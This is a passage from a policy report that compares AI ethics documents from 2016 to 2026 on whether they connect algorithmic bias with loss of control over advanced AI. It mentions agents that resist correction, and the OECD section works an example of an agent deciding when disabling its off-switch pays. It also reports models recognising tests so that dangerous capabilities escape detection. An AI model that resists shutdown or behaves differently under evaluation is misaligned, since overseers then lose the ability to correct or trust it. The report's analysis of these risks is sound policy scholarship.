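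Eric Horvitz is a less encouraging case. He and Suleyman were the Partnership's first co-chairs, and he had organised a study that covered superintelligence and sat on IEEE's committee on autonomous weapons. When the Partnership launched, Xconomy reported him asking whether people could see the "encoded tradeoffs" in a system and "change them to align with their own ethical sense". This idea could have served both concerns. A court could see that a risk score produces more false positives in order to miss fewer reoffenders, and the operators of an agent could see what it would give up to reach its goal. The tenets reduced the idea to making systems understandable "for purposes of explaining the technology" and left out letting people change the tradeoffs.

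IEEE's chapter on weapons recommends "meaningful human control" and audit trails, but the Partnership on AI's tenets, published earlier, do not mention weapons. Horvitz's later work for the Partnership could have added this material, but the tenets kept their original wording.

Overlapping membership helped phrases and subjects spread, but there is little sign that it spread the arguments behind them. A phrase such as "safe and secure" fits into any list, but the argument for addressing two concerns together needs space and someone willing to defend it.

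### Two documents with one concern each

Two documents from the spring of 2018 show that drafters who dealt with one concern could make more demanding commitments than those in the tenets of the Partnership on AI. OpenAI published its Charter on 9 April. Amnesty International and Access Now led the drafting of the Toronto Declaration, which came out on 16 May at a conference on digital rights. Both concerns were well represented in the Partnership by then. OpenAI had a seat on its board, and Amnesty had joined in the autumn of 2017 as one of 21 new members, along with the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a Berkeley research group on control of advanced systems.

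The Toronto Declaration concerns, in the words of its full title, "the right to equality and non-discrimination in machine learning systems". It takes its definition of discrimination from international law, under which a distinction can be discriminatory because of its "purpose or effect". Because the definition includes effects, it could cover Hardt's name classifier, which would wrongly flag members of a small ethnic group even though nobody intended it to. A company held to the Asilomar principles could reply that none of them mentions such a case.

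The Toronto Declaration also gives different duties to governments and companies. Governments should assess the effects of a system before they buy it, during development and throughout its use. They should disclose where they use machine learning, and should not use "black box" systems in high-risk settings. Companies should submit systems with a significant risk of human rights abuses to independent audits. If the risk of discrimination is too high or impossible to reduce, they should not deploy the system in that setting. Victims should have a remedy, which may include compensation and sanctions against those responsible.

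COMPAS shows how much the Toronto Declaration adds to Asilomar's principle 8. Principle 8 would have required that a competent authority be able to audit an explanation of Paul Zilly's score. The Toronto Declaration would also have required Wisconsin to look for discriminatory effects before its courts used the tool, and probably to do without it as long as Northpointe kept the calculation secret. But the declaration does not choose between predictive parity and equal error rates, so a county that bought COMPAS could have assessed it by predictive parity, Northpointe's measure, and found no discrimination.

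The OpenAI Charter is much shorter and concerns general AI, which OpenAI defined as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Its best-known commitment addresses the race that Bostrom and the Asilomar drafters worried about. OpenAI promised to stop competing with another project and start assisting it if that project shares OpenAI's values, takes safety seriously and comes close to building general AI first. The Charter gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. OpenAI also expected safety and security concerns to make it publish less of its research.

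Asilomar's principle 5 only asks teams to cooperate, whereas the Charter describes a considerable sacrifice that one team would make, and roughly when. The Charter still leaves OpenAI a good deal of freedom, because OpenAI decides whether a competitor shares its values and how likely the competitor is to succeed. If it put that likelihood at 45 per cent, it could keep competing without breaking its promise. But outsiders can at least ask OpenAI for its estimate, whereas a general call for cooperation doesn't require one.

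The OpenAI Charter does not mention discrimination, and the Toronto Declaration does not mention general AI. *Ethically Aligned Design* makes specific recommendations on both, so a document can cover both concerns and still be specific. The two single-concern documents are both clear about who must act. The Toronto Declaration addresses states and companies separately, and the Charter makes commitments only for OpenAI. Most of the Asilomar principles and Montreal clauses describe what AI systems or AI development should be like without specifying who is responsible for making them so.

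The Toronto Declaration also supplies a rule missing from the White House report, which had a rule against deploying unsafe systems but none against deploying unfair ones. The two rules could be combined into a single condition for release, that a system stays out of use if its developers cannot reduce the risk of serious harm to an acceptable level. A joint document could have stated this condition for both concerns, on the grounds that the people who bear the harm usually have no part in the decision to release. The condition would work better for risk scores than for advanced agents, which might do damage before release.

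### From six documents to five principles

By 2018 there were enough lists of principles for scholars to start combining them. *AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls, Beltrametti and colleagues, 2018), a framework for AI policy in Europe, combined principles from six documents. Four were the Asilomar principles, the Partnership's tenets, the draft Montreal Declaration and the general principles from version 2 of *Ethically Aligned Design*. The other two came from a European advisory group on ethics and a committee of the British House of Lords. The European Union's 2019 guidelines drew on *AI4People*.

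Floridi and colleagues counted 47 principles in these documents and sorted them under five headings. They took four from medical ethics: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy and justice. The fifth, explicability, covers both how a system works and who is responsible for the way it works.

The selection of material limited how much of the documents' long-term concern could appear in the comparison. The comparison used only the five general principles from IEEE, which excluded the chapter on superintelligence. It used three of the Partnership's tenets, leaving out those about the Partnership's own organisation. It did include 18 of the 23 Asilomar principles, among them all five on longer-term issues.

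Floridi and colleagues split up those five. They put recursive self-improvement and caution about the limits of AI's capabilities under non-maleficence, with privacy and the arms race in autonomous weapons. They put Asilomar's "common good" under beneficence, with the House of Lords committee's view that AI should serve the common good. The Asilomar principle is about superintelligence, while the committee's is about AI of every kind, so combining them dropped the special condition on superintelligence. The Montreal project's comparison of earlier documents had treated the Asilomar principle the same way.

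On non-maleficence, Floridi and colleagues observed that the source documents leave unclear whether people should guard against the developers of AI or the technology itself, "Frankenstein or his monster". The first concern applies to COMPAS, where the question is what its makers and users did, and the second to an agent that resists correction. The paper put both under one heading, exposing the ambiguity without resolving it.

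The treatment of autonomy in "AI4People" comes closer to addressing deployed algorithms and future agents together. Floridi and colleagues quoted the clause in the Montreal draft about controlling the autonomy of computer systems, which the Montreal drafters later deleted. They concluded that people should keep the power to decide which decisions to delegate and should be able to take a delegated decision back, as a pilot does by switching off the autopilot. The same reason would support a judge's right to overrule a score and an operator's ability to halt an agent. But an advanced agent, unlike an autopilot, might try to stay on. The principle states what people should be able to do, but the hard part with such agents is making sure that people still can.

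The paper ends with 20 recommendations, most of them about institutions for AI already in use. One proposes audits to look for unwanted consequences such as unfair bias, and a "solidarity mechanism" for severe risks, perhaps with the help of insurers. Insurance would be of little use in a catastrophe that also destroyed the insurers, and the recommendation does not explain how bias and severe risk are related.

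Some of the people who combined the lists had also helped write them. Four of the 13 people who wrote *AI4People*, Rossi, Raja Chatila, Virginia Dignum and Ugo Pagallo, had been members of IEEE's committees in 2016. Their knowledge was useful, but this overlap makes the agreement the paper found among the six documents less surprising. The repeated phrases at Asilomar also show that the documents were not independent.

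### A criticism of what the statements share

Greene, Hoffmann and Stark (2019) viewed the agreement less favorably. In *Better, Nicer, Clearer, Fairer*, they examined prominent statements on ethical AI, including the Partnership's tenets and the Montreal Declaration. They used frame analysis rather than counting themes. Frame analysis is a method from sociology for identifying what a text takes for granted and which questions it therefore rules out.

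One study found that the statements tend to present ethical AI as a concern of all humanity, to be managed by experts, with other stakeholders included mainly for legitimacy. The statements treat the spread of AI as inevitable and place ethical problems in a system's design more often than in the business that sells it. They therefore propose building better systems and rarely discuss whether to build them at all.

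Treating every problem as a design fault that experts should correct helps to explain how the same list could include both biased scores and uncontrollable agents. The emphasis on humanity may also explain why some of the lists do not mention discrimination. Human extinction would affect everyone, so it suits a text written on behalf of everyone, whereas a drafter who names discrimination has to say that some groups are worse off and that others may be responsible.

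These texts consider only briefly whether to go ahead with a system at all. In the Montreal Declaration, Université de Montréal set out to "guide the digital transition", which assumes that the transition is coming. But clause 6.2 calls for AI to help eliminate "relationships of domination" based on power, wealth or knowledge, which suggests a concern with more than design faults. The White House report's rule against deploying systems that nobody can show to be safe implies that some systems should stay out of use. In the tenets, members promise to oppose the development and use of AI that would violate human rights.

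### What the counts recorded and missed

Other scholars counted how often each theme appeared in larger collections of documents. *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (Zeng, Lu and Huangfu, 2018) compared sets of principles by their keywords. For *The Global Landscape of AI Ethics Guidelines*, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) searched much more widely and coded the texts by hand. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2020) covered a smaller group of major guidelines. *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld, Achten, Hilligoss and colleagues, 2020) mapped documents from governments, companies and campaigners.

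| Study | Documents | Categories | Fairness | Nearest category to the long-term concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | 27 | 10 topics | A topic of its own | General AI and superintelligence, a topic of its own |
| Jobin and colleagues | 84 | 11 principles | 68 documents | Non-maleficence, 60 documents |
| Hagendorff | 22 | 22 issues | In the group of accountability, privacy and fairness, found in about 80 per cent | Human oversight and control; safety |
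| Fjeld and colleagues | 36 | 8 themes with 47 principles | All 36 documents | "Consideration of long term effects", about a third of documents |

Only Zeng and colleagues had a category for general AI and superintelligence. They concluded that no set of principles was complete, and argued for linking the sets instead of choosing one. Their links connect passages on the same topic in different documents. A reader can use them to compare what IEEE and the Asilomar drafters wrote about superintelligence, but not to find out whether either group connected superintelligence with bias.

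The long-term concern is hard to find in Jobin and colleagues' study. Their code for non-maleficence includes safety, security, prevention and "non-subversion", the heading of Asilomar's principle 17 on the power that highly advanced AI gives to those who control it. They reported that harm in the guidelines mostly meant discrimination, violation of privacy or bodily harm. The figure of 60 documents is almost no guide to how many dealt with loss of control, because it could include both a guideline on secure passwords and one on self-improving machines.

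Hagendorff's 22 issues are more detailed. They include the hidden labour behind AI, whistleblower protection and the arms race, but not general AI, even though his sample included the OpenAI Charter. He suggested that accountability, privacy and fairness are popular because engineers can turn them into technical problems with technical solutions. This is plausible for privacy and some measures of fairness. His explanation also implies that guidelines would seldom address the control of advanced agents, since nobody had a reliable technical solution.

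Fjeld and colleagues defined their category of long-term effects by time, although its name makes it look like a better match. It covers the likely effects of AI, particularly those in the distant future. A rule about the energy that data centres will use in 2080 could qualify, while a rule about an agent that might escape control next year might not. The long-term concern is about capability, so a count of references to the distant future can include unrelated rules and leave out relevant ones.

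*Principled Artificial Intelligence* found the theme of fairness in every document it reviewed, including the Partnership on AI's tenets, which contain no word for bias or discrimination. The tenets probably qualified because the theme includes "inclusiveness in impact", a fair distribution of AI's benefits, and the first tenet promises to benefit as many people as possible. A company could make that promise and still sell a tool accused of racial bias, as Northpointe's COMPAS was.

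All four studies record whether a theme is present. Even with perfect categories, that would not show whether a document connects its themes. In a table with one column for bias and another for loss of control, *Ethically Aligned Design* would get a mark in both. So would a document containing the invented rule from the opening section, in which one outside body tests for unequal errors and for resistance to shutdown, and the drafter explains why. Only the second document connects the two concerns, and finding that difference requires reading the passages for the reason.

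## What later documents did with the two concerns

In June 2018 the European Commission set up a group of 52 experts to write ethics guidelines for AI. In its first draft, the group adopted all five principles that *AI4People* had distilled from earlier lists. None of the five mentioned advanced AI. Some members of the group wrote a separate passage about it, and it was the subject that divided the group most.

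### The European draft of December 2018

The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI released its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on 18 December 2018. One of its ten requirements for AI systems was non-discrimination, which covered unintended discrimination, for example when a system learns from incomplete data. Under the draft's principle of justice, people would have an effective remedy for harm.

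The group's advice on data was weaker. It wrote that in a large enough data set human errors "will be diluted", because correct actions usually outnumber them. This works only for random errors. Suppose people in two districts commit the same number of offences, but police record 30 of every 100 in one and 15 of every 100 in the other. A data set ten times as large will still show twice as much crime in the first district.

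The long-term concern came last in a list of five "critical concerns", after identification without consent, AI that passes for human, the scoring of citizens, and autonomous weapons. The group's examples were AI with conscious experience, AI that acts on its own moral judgements, and general AI that improves itself without supervision. It thought such developments might be very unlikely but very harmful, and recommended investing in research to reduce the uncertainty.

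The group explained in a footnote that it worried about self-improvement because a system given the right values might lose them as each version built the next. To take an invented figure, if each version had a 99 per cent chance of passing the values on intact, they would have about a 61 per cent chance of lasting through 50 versions. Bostrom had argued that agents have a reason to keep their goals unchanged, but an agent that wants to do so can still fail when it builds a successor it does not fully understand.

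The group was less careful about probability. It suggested the risks were very unlikely, then compared them to "black swans", which it defined as events whose probability nobody can compute. It also made the passage easy to reject by listing consciousness alongside self-improvement. A reader who finds conscious machines absurd may dismiss the whole list, although an agent does not have to be conscious to resist being switched off.

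The draft's most promising connection between the two concerns is in its requirement for human oversight. The group wanted more testing and stricter governance for systems with more autonomy, and more or earlier human intervention for systems with more impact on society. COMPAS had hardly any autonomy but a large impact, while an advanced agent would have a great deal of both. The group also wanted systems to keep behaving as intended "when feedback signals become sparser", which is close to what "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" called scalable oversight. This requirement could have integrated the two concerns if the group had added a sentence on why autonomy and impact both call for human control. The group did not do so, and its passage on self-improving AI does not mention the requirement, so the draft lists the concerns side by side.

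### What changed by April 2019

More than 500 people and organisations commented on the draft. Smuha (2019), in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, writes that the commenters were as divided over general AI as the experts. Smuha coordinated the expert group for the Commission and recalls that its members argued about the subject until the last hour of their last meeting. The Commission published the final text, *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, on 8 April 2019.

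| | Draft, December 2018 | Final guidelines, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical principles | Five | Four, without beneficence |
| Fairness | "Non-Discrimination", one of ten requirements | "Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness", one of seven |
| Place of the critical concerns | First chapter | Last section, after the assessment list |
| Examples of long-term concerns | In the main text, with a footnote explaining each | In a single footnote, which adds that many consider them unrealistic |
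| Response to long-term concerns | Invest in research | Assess them regularly |
| Conflicts between principles | "No set way" to resolve them | Stop if no trade-off is ethically acceptable |

The section on long-term risks kept its old heading and a short paragraph, but no longer included the call for investment or the explanation of how a self-improving system might lose its values. Klöver and Fanta slightly overstated the cuts in *No red lines* when they reported that the section had "disappeared completely" apart from the footnote.

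Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz who belonged to the group, was the best-known critic of its guidelines. In an op-ed excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called them "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague" and said that they ignored long-term risks. He also called them the best in the world on the subject. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, Haggstrom (2019) recounts working with Metzinger on text that the final version omitted, and shares his disappointment.

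Metzinger mostly blamed industry. In slides for an event at the European Parliament, Metzinger (2019) counted 23 company representatives and only four philosophers among the 52 members. He and Urs Bergmann of the online retailer Zalando had the task of drawing up "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. He told Klöver and Fanta that industry members had pushed to remove the term, and Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC gave a similar account. Much of the softening must have happened before the first public draft in December, which already listed citizen scoring and autonomous weapons under "critical concerns".

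Industry is less likely to have been responsible for the cuts to the long-term passage. According to Klöver and Fanta, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who had both helped to write *AI4People*, threatened to leave the group if the passage stayed. Smuha adds that members often did not divide along stakeholder lines on general AI. Nearly everyone accepted that long-term risks were worth assessing, but they disagreed about whether general AI was one of them. Under the rules, members were to seek consensus before voting, so a threat by two prominent academics had influence. All the members eventually signed, and nobody used the right to publish a dissenting opinion.

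The group's reason for doubt is now partly out of date. It wrote in the draft that all current AI was "domain-specific" and needed trained scientists and engineers to specify its targets precisely. That was a fair description in 2018, but anyone can now give a chatbot a new task in ordinary language. Metzinger (2025), in *Applied ethics*, complained that "overconfident experts and industrial lobbyists" had dismissed artificial consciousness in 2019, whereas "now it is everywhere". He was writing about the debate and did not claim that any machine was conscious.

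The final guidelines handled conflicts better than the draft. Where no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, the group wrote, the development, deployment and use of a system "should not proceed in that form". Unlike the White House report's rule, this one covers unfair systems as well as unsafe ones. Because it includes development, it could also stop a dangerous agent while it was still in the laboratory. The group's justification was that some rights, such as human dignity, are absolute. This reason applies well to a system that degrades the people it rates. It does little to address an agent that might escape control, because people are more likely to disagree about how probable the harm is than about whether it would be acceptable.

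The final guidelines treat the long-term concern as secondary. They make fairness a requirement, with questions for developers to answer, but leave general AI as a topic to revisit from time to time. In July 2020 the group turned the requirements into a self-assessment checklist.

### The OECD principles and the power to override

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted its AI principles in May 2019 and revised them in 2024. The principles, which are not binding, were the first intergovernmental standard on AI. According to the OECD's *Evolving with innovation*, 47 jurisdictions, including the European Union, had endorsed them by the time they were revised.

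The OECD's AI principles included fairness from the start. Principle 1.2 of the 2019 text asked those who build or run AI to respect "non-discrimination and equality" and to have safeguards, such as a "capacity for human determination". The 2024 wording, in the OECD's *Shaping a human-centric approach to artificial intelligence*, refers to human agency and oversight, and says the safeguards should also address uses outside a system's intended purpose. The use of COMPAS to sentence Paul Zilly was one such use. Like the other documents, the principles do not specify which measure of fairness a court should use.

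The addition most relevant to the long-term concern is in principle 1.4. The OECD's *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)* calls for mechanisms, "as appropriate", to ensure that people can override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm or exhibits "undesired behaviour". Digital Policy Alert, which compared the two texts, counts this as one of three new provisions.

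A county could use the OECD provision to retire a biased risk score, and a laboratory could use it to shut down an agent, but its wording does not distinguish the two cases. The power to override a risk score has almost no drawbacks. An agent that anticipates being overridden, however, may do better by disabling its switch first. Suppose it expects to score 100 points if it keeps running, and would lose 5 by disabling the switch. If operators intervene 2 per cent of the time, it loses only 2 points on average by leaving the switch alone, so disabling it is not worthwhile. If a new policy leads them to intervene 10 per cent of the time, the agent gains an average of 5 points by disabling the switch. Operators of an advanced agent therefore need a switch that is hard to disable, or an agent designed to be indifferent to shutdown, before they start using the switch more often.

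The principles also contain a method that covers both bias and safety. In 2019 the OECD said AI actors should systematically manage risks, including bias and safety, at every stage of a system's life. In the 2024 version, which LexBlog reproduces, this duty falls under accountability and covers "harmful bias", safety, security and privacy. The OECD explains that the approach can help people identify, assess, prioritise and mitigate risks that affect how a system behaves, but that is true of almost any risk in any industry. The OECD doesn't explain how experience measuring unequal error rates would help someone inspect an agent, and the rest of the duty would stand if bias were removed from the list.

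It is doubtful how far the OECD had advanced AI in mind. *Evolving with innovation*, which gives its writers' own views, says that the principles address "tangible AI risks" and that the OECD deals with "hypothetical scenarios" in other ways, such as horizon scanning. The principles are best classed as shared wording, although they now have a procedure behind them, unlike the phrase "robust, reliable, trustworthy" in the Partnership's tenets, which never had one.

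### The Bletchley Declaration

Until 2023, governments tended to put the long-term concern second. The Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union agreed to at the AI Safety Summit in Britain on 1 November 2023, nearly reversed that order.

The signatories dealt with present risks first. They listed issues including fairness, accountability, bias mitigation and privacy, called them all "critically important" and affirmed the urgency of addressing them. They then turned to "frontier" AI, meaning highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional, and of control problems "relating to alignment with human intent". They called understanding these risks "especially urgent". The practical agenda at the end, on shared scientific evidence and safety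 testing, addresses frontier risk.

Before the summit began, more than 100 organisations and individuals called it a "missed opportunity" in an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. The Trades Union Congress, the Open Rights Group and the campaign group Connected by Data coordinated the letter. The signatories complained that the summit shut out the workers and communities most affected by AI, and they gave examples of harm already happening, such as an algorithm that fires someone or marks them down for a loan because of their postcode. The US vice-president, Kamala Harris, made a related point in London on the day of the declaration, when she asked whether it is not existential for an elderly man if a faulty algorithm throws him off his health plan.

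Before the summit, the British government said that its focus on frontier AI was not meant to play down bias and discrimination, which it thought existing international processes and national policy could handle better. The summit also included a discussion of how frontier AI might affect society, which covered bias.

This division of labour is reasonable if the other processes do their share. The OECD principles were one such process, but they are not binding. Frontier risk, meanwhile, got a new institution with staff and access to models. Britain's AI Safety Institute was originally meant to study both societal harms and loss of control, so it might have become the kind of single body that the invented rule in the opening section describes. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said that it would not focus on bias.

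Fairness is slightly secondary to the frontier agenda in the declaration. Removing the paragraph on fairness and bias would not change that agenda, and the signatories gave no reason why work on one should help the other.

### The International AI Safety Report

The summit also led to a scientific review, the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs. It summarises research for governments and does not recommend particular policies. The first full edition, published in January 2025, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It classes bias and loss of control as malfunctions, in neighbouring sections, and privacy as a systemic risk.

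None of the five documents of 2016–2018 had put discrimination and loss of control in one category. The category makes some sense, since in both cases a system may do something its developer or user did not intend. But it fits some cases of bias badly, because a hiring tool that copies an employer's past preferences may be working as the employer wished.

In the section on bias, the writers could cite measurements of systems in use. They described loss of control, in the other section, as a hypothetical future scenario in which no one controls AI and there is no clear way to regain control, and reported that experts disagreed widely about how likely it was.

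The 2025 edition did more to connect the two concerns in its discussion of methods. It explained that developers understand little about how their models work internally and mostly test them with "spot checks" of behaviour in particular situations. Such checks can miss hazards because test conditions differ from the real world. This applies both to a model that treats job applicants equally in 500 test cases but unequally in a real office and to an agent that behaves well in a laboratory but not outside it. The edition thus identified a testing method common to both concerns and explained its limits. Unlike the White House report's link between fairness and safety, this argument extends to systems that people might fail to control. On this point, the 2025 edition connected the concerns more closely than any of the five earlier documents did. The connection is still partial, because the edition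 made the argument about general-purpose AI as a whole and left readers to apply it to bias and loss of control together.

The second edition, of February 2026, found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities might go unnoticed before release. This finding could have strengthened the link between the two concerns, because a model that recognises a safety test may also recognise a fairness test, especially one made up of matched applications that differ only in the name. Bias auditors would then have the same problem as inspectors looking for a treacherous turn.

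The report's second edition narrowed its scope to emerging risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. Its malfunctions category now consists of reliability problems and loss of control, and bias no longer has a section. The three categories of risk did not change. Similarly, IEEE did not need to restructure *Ethically Aligned Design* when it left out superintelligence.

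## Arguments for and against treating the two concerns together

The people who drafted these documents rarely explained why they treated fairness and loss of control together or separately, but academics did. On 6 October 2016, six days before the White House published its report, Baum (2016) wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that nobody had to choose between short-term and long-term threats from AI, because some actions would address both.

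### Work that both camps could support

Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, developed the argument at length two years later. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called the camps "presentists", who want attention to go to existing and near-term AI, and "futurists", who want it to go to AI that could transform the world. The argument has three steps:

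1. Many people in both camps want AI to benefit society, although they disagree about which effects matter most.
2. Some activities improve the effects of both present and future AI.
3. Both camps can support those activities without settling their disagreement.

Baum's argument is more modest than the White House's claim that the right policies were almost the same whether or not fears of superintelligence were justified. It requires only that some activities serve both people concerned with deployed algorithms and people concerned with future agents. Baum proposed three: technical research, policy, and changing the norms of AI researchers.

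Baum wanted more researchers to care about how AI affects society, and thought present issues such as discrimination were the easiest way to interest them. Futurists would gain because these norms might last until the future AI they were concerned with arrived, and because some recruits would start to think about future generations. Presentists might not gain. Suppose a campaign raises the number of researchers working on present harms from 100 to 150. If 30 of them then move to long-term work, 120 remain and both camps are better off, but if 60 move, only 90 remain and cooperating has left the presentists with fewer people than they started with.

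The technical proposal is stronger. Baum's example was "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", whose co-author Dario Amodei had said in an interview that its problems mattered for both near-term and long-term AI. But the paper is about accidents. It connects the safety of today's robots with that of future agents, and including discrimination requires a further argument, such as the resemblance between Hardt's name classifier and a robot that games its reward.

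Baum argues in his policy proposal that lawyers and officials who learn how present systems work will be better prepared for later ones, and that a sufficiently general rule can outlast changes in technology. His example is "choose the AI design that is more beneficial to society". This rule would certainly last, but it only gives the two concerns common wording, and it is as easy to uphold as the Partnership on AI's tenets.

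Baum argued that the camps are divided because futurists who value all lives equally, including those of people not yet born, may see racial bias in sentencing as a small matter unless it changes the long-term course of civilisation. Baum found this ironic, since the same principle of equality leads other people to oppose the bias.

In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh appealed to each camp's own interests. Cave had been a member of IEEE's committee on embedding values. He and ÓhÉigeartaigh argued that people worried about the long term should study present issues, because today's research directions, policies and collaborations could greatly affect later outcomes. People worried about the short term could use the other camp's forecasts and contingency plans.

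The first half of this exchange is more convincing than the second. If governments get used to buying software they cannot inspect, they will find it harder to demand inspection of advanced agents. A forecast of AI in 2040 does not help a defendant who will be sentenced next week, though it might help a county that is about to sign a ten-year contract for risk scores and wants to know what the vendor could add to the product in that time.

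### Four distinctions inside "near-term" and "long-term"

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, questioned whether the issues fall into two sets. They argued that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" conflate four separate matters of degree: how advanced the AI is (capabilities), how far ahead its effects lie (impacts), how well people understand the issue (certainty), and how large the harm could be (extremity).

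People have argued past each other by confusing when superhuman AI will arrive with whether to prepare for it now. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni used a survey to show that few experts expected superhuman AI soon, and took this as an answer to Bostrom's argument. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that the argument did not depend on superintelligence arriving soon. According to Prunkl and Whittlestone, the real disagreement was about how important and feasible it was to work on the problem already.

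The four dimensions can also sort individual clauses. The table applies them to one clause from the Montreal Declaration and one from the Asilomar principles.

| | Montreal clause 7.4, against locking people into a profile | Asilomar principle 22, on strict control of self-improving AI |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Existing systems, such as software that monitors pupils | Far beyond the systems of 2017 |
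| Impacts | Decades, if a profile follows a child into adult life | Possibly permanent |
| Certainty | Fairly high, since schools and firms already profile people | Low |
| Extremity | Serious for each person affected | Possibly everyone alive |

Most readers would call the first clause near-term and the second long-term. The clauses differ in capabilities, certainty and extremity, but both concern effects that may be very hard to undo. A drafter could have covered both with a single duty to keep important decisions reversible, and given the reason. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought researchers had neglected such questions, including whether injustices caused by current algorithms could have irreversible consequences for inequality. They placed most of their own research in this area.

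Their analysis removes a bad reason for treating the two concerns separately, but it does not show that the same work would address both. For example, a school can make a child's profile reversible by deleting it after a year, but nobody has an equally simple way to reverse a system that rewrites itself.

### Agreement on a practice without agreement on reasons

This report counts a document as integrated only if its drafters explain why one method, duty or institution serves both concerns. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) give reason to doubt that such an explanation is necessary. They borrow the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people who disagree about principles agree on a particular decision without resolving that disagreement. For example, two city councillors may both vote to close a road to cars, one for cleaner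 air and the other for children's safety.

Applied to AI, the argument runs as follows:

1. The two camps disagree about values and forecasts, and are unlikely to settle this soon.
2. They may still favour the same policy, each for its own reasons.
3. Policy is needed now, so waiting for a shared theory would cost both camps.
4. They should adopt the policies they both favour and continue to disagree about the rest.

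If this is right, a list of practices may be quite useful even without explanations, but the documents of 2016–2018 share few practices. Testing before release comes closest to being a shared one. IEEE and the Montreal drafters wanted outsiders to be able to check systems, but the Partnership's tenets do not mention tests. All five texts say that AI should be safe and understandable, but they do not agree on who should check this, when, or what should happen if a system fails.

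The documents are poor examples of the kind of agreement Sunstein describes, in which councillors agree on a road while differing about principles. The drafters agreed on principles but left open what anyone should do. Stix and Maas themselves warn that agreement on vague principles alone could be the worst of both worlds. The Partnership on AI's incident database is a better example, because members could use it without agreeing on how to label the failures in it.

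Stix and Maas are right that people can found an institution without a shared theory, but running one without a shared theory is harder. Suppose both camps support a testing body, each for its own reasons, and the body has 1,000 hours of staff time a year. Comparing error rates between groups would take 700 hours, and testing resistance to shutdown would take another 700. The agreement to create the body would give its director no basis for dividing the time. If the agreement stated a reason, such as the need to look for harms that developers' own targets leave out, the director would at least have grounds to start with the systems whose targets leave out the most.

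### The distraction argument

Kate Crawford gave the case against joining the concerns its best-known form in *The New York Times* in 2016. In a passage that Baum quotes as representative, she described warnings about superintelligence as "hand-wringing" and "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today", including racism and sexism built into algorithms. Critics of the 2023 pause letter and of the Bletchley summit later made similar objections. The argument can be set out in four steps:

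1. Talk of superintelligence attracts attention from the public, politicians and funders.
2. Their attention is limited, so some of it comes at the expense of present harm.
3. With less attention, people do less about present harm.
4. The companies that cause the harm benefit, because the discussion moves from what they have done to what a future machine might do.

A June 2023 editorial in *Nature* made the same complaint, urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a reply to the editorial, asks why people should not care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. People can care about both, but that does not answer step 2, because a parliamentary committee with time for one bill still has to choose.

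Most of the dispute is therefore about facts. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the argument on the public in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Participants read five news items about either AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, except for a control group, which read none. All participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how large the impact would be.

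If the distraction argument holds for individuals, people who have just read about existential risk should give immediate risks lower ratings than the control group does. The table shows the differences. The adjusted p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the news items had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested.

| Rating of immediate risks | Experiment | Scale | Difference from control group | Adjusted p-value |
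|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven differences go against the distraction argument, although only one of the six is statistically significant. The seventh, the rating of impact in the second experiment, fell by 0.42 points and narrowly missed significance. The third experiment did not reproduce the fall. Its unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies a 95 per cent confidence interval from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a fall as large as the earlier one is unlikely among the people it tested. However, the two experiments differed. Half the participants in the second were British, and each participant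 rated one statement about immediate risks, whereas participants in the third were all American and rated every statement. Hoes and Gilardi reasonably concluded that they had found no consistent evidence of distraction.

The experiments are less informative about step 2, because participants using a rating scale can give both discrimination and extinction nine out of ten, whereas a minister with one budget has to divide it between them. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes the result to show that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". More cautiously, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts the finding as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

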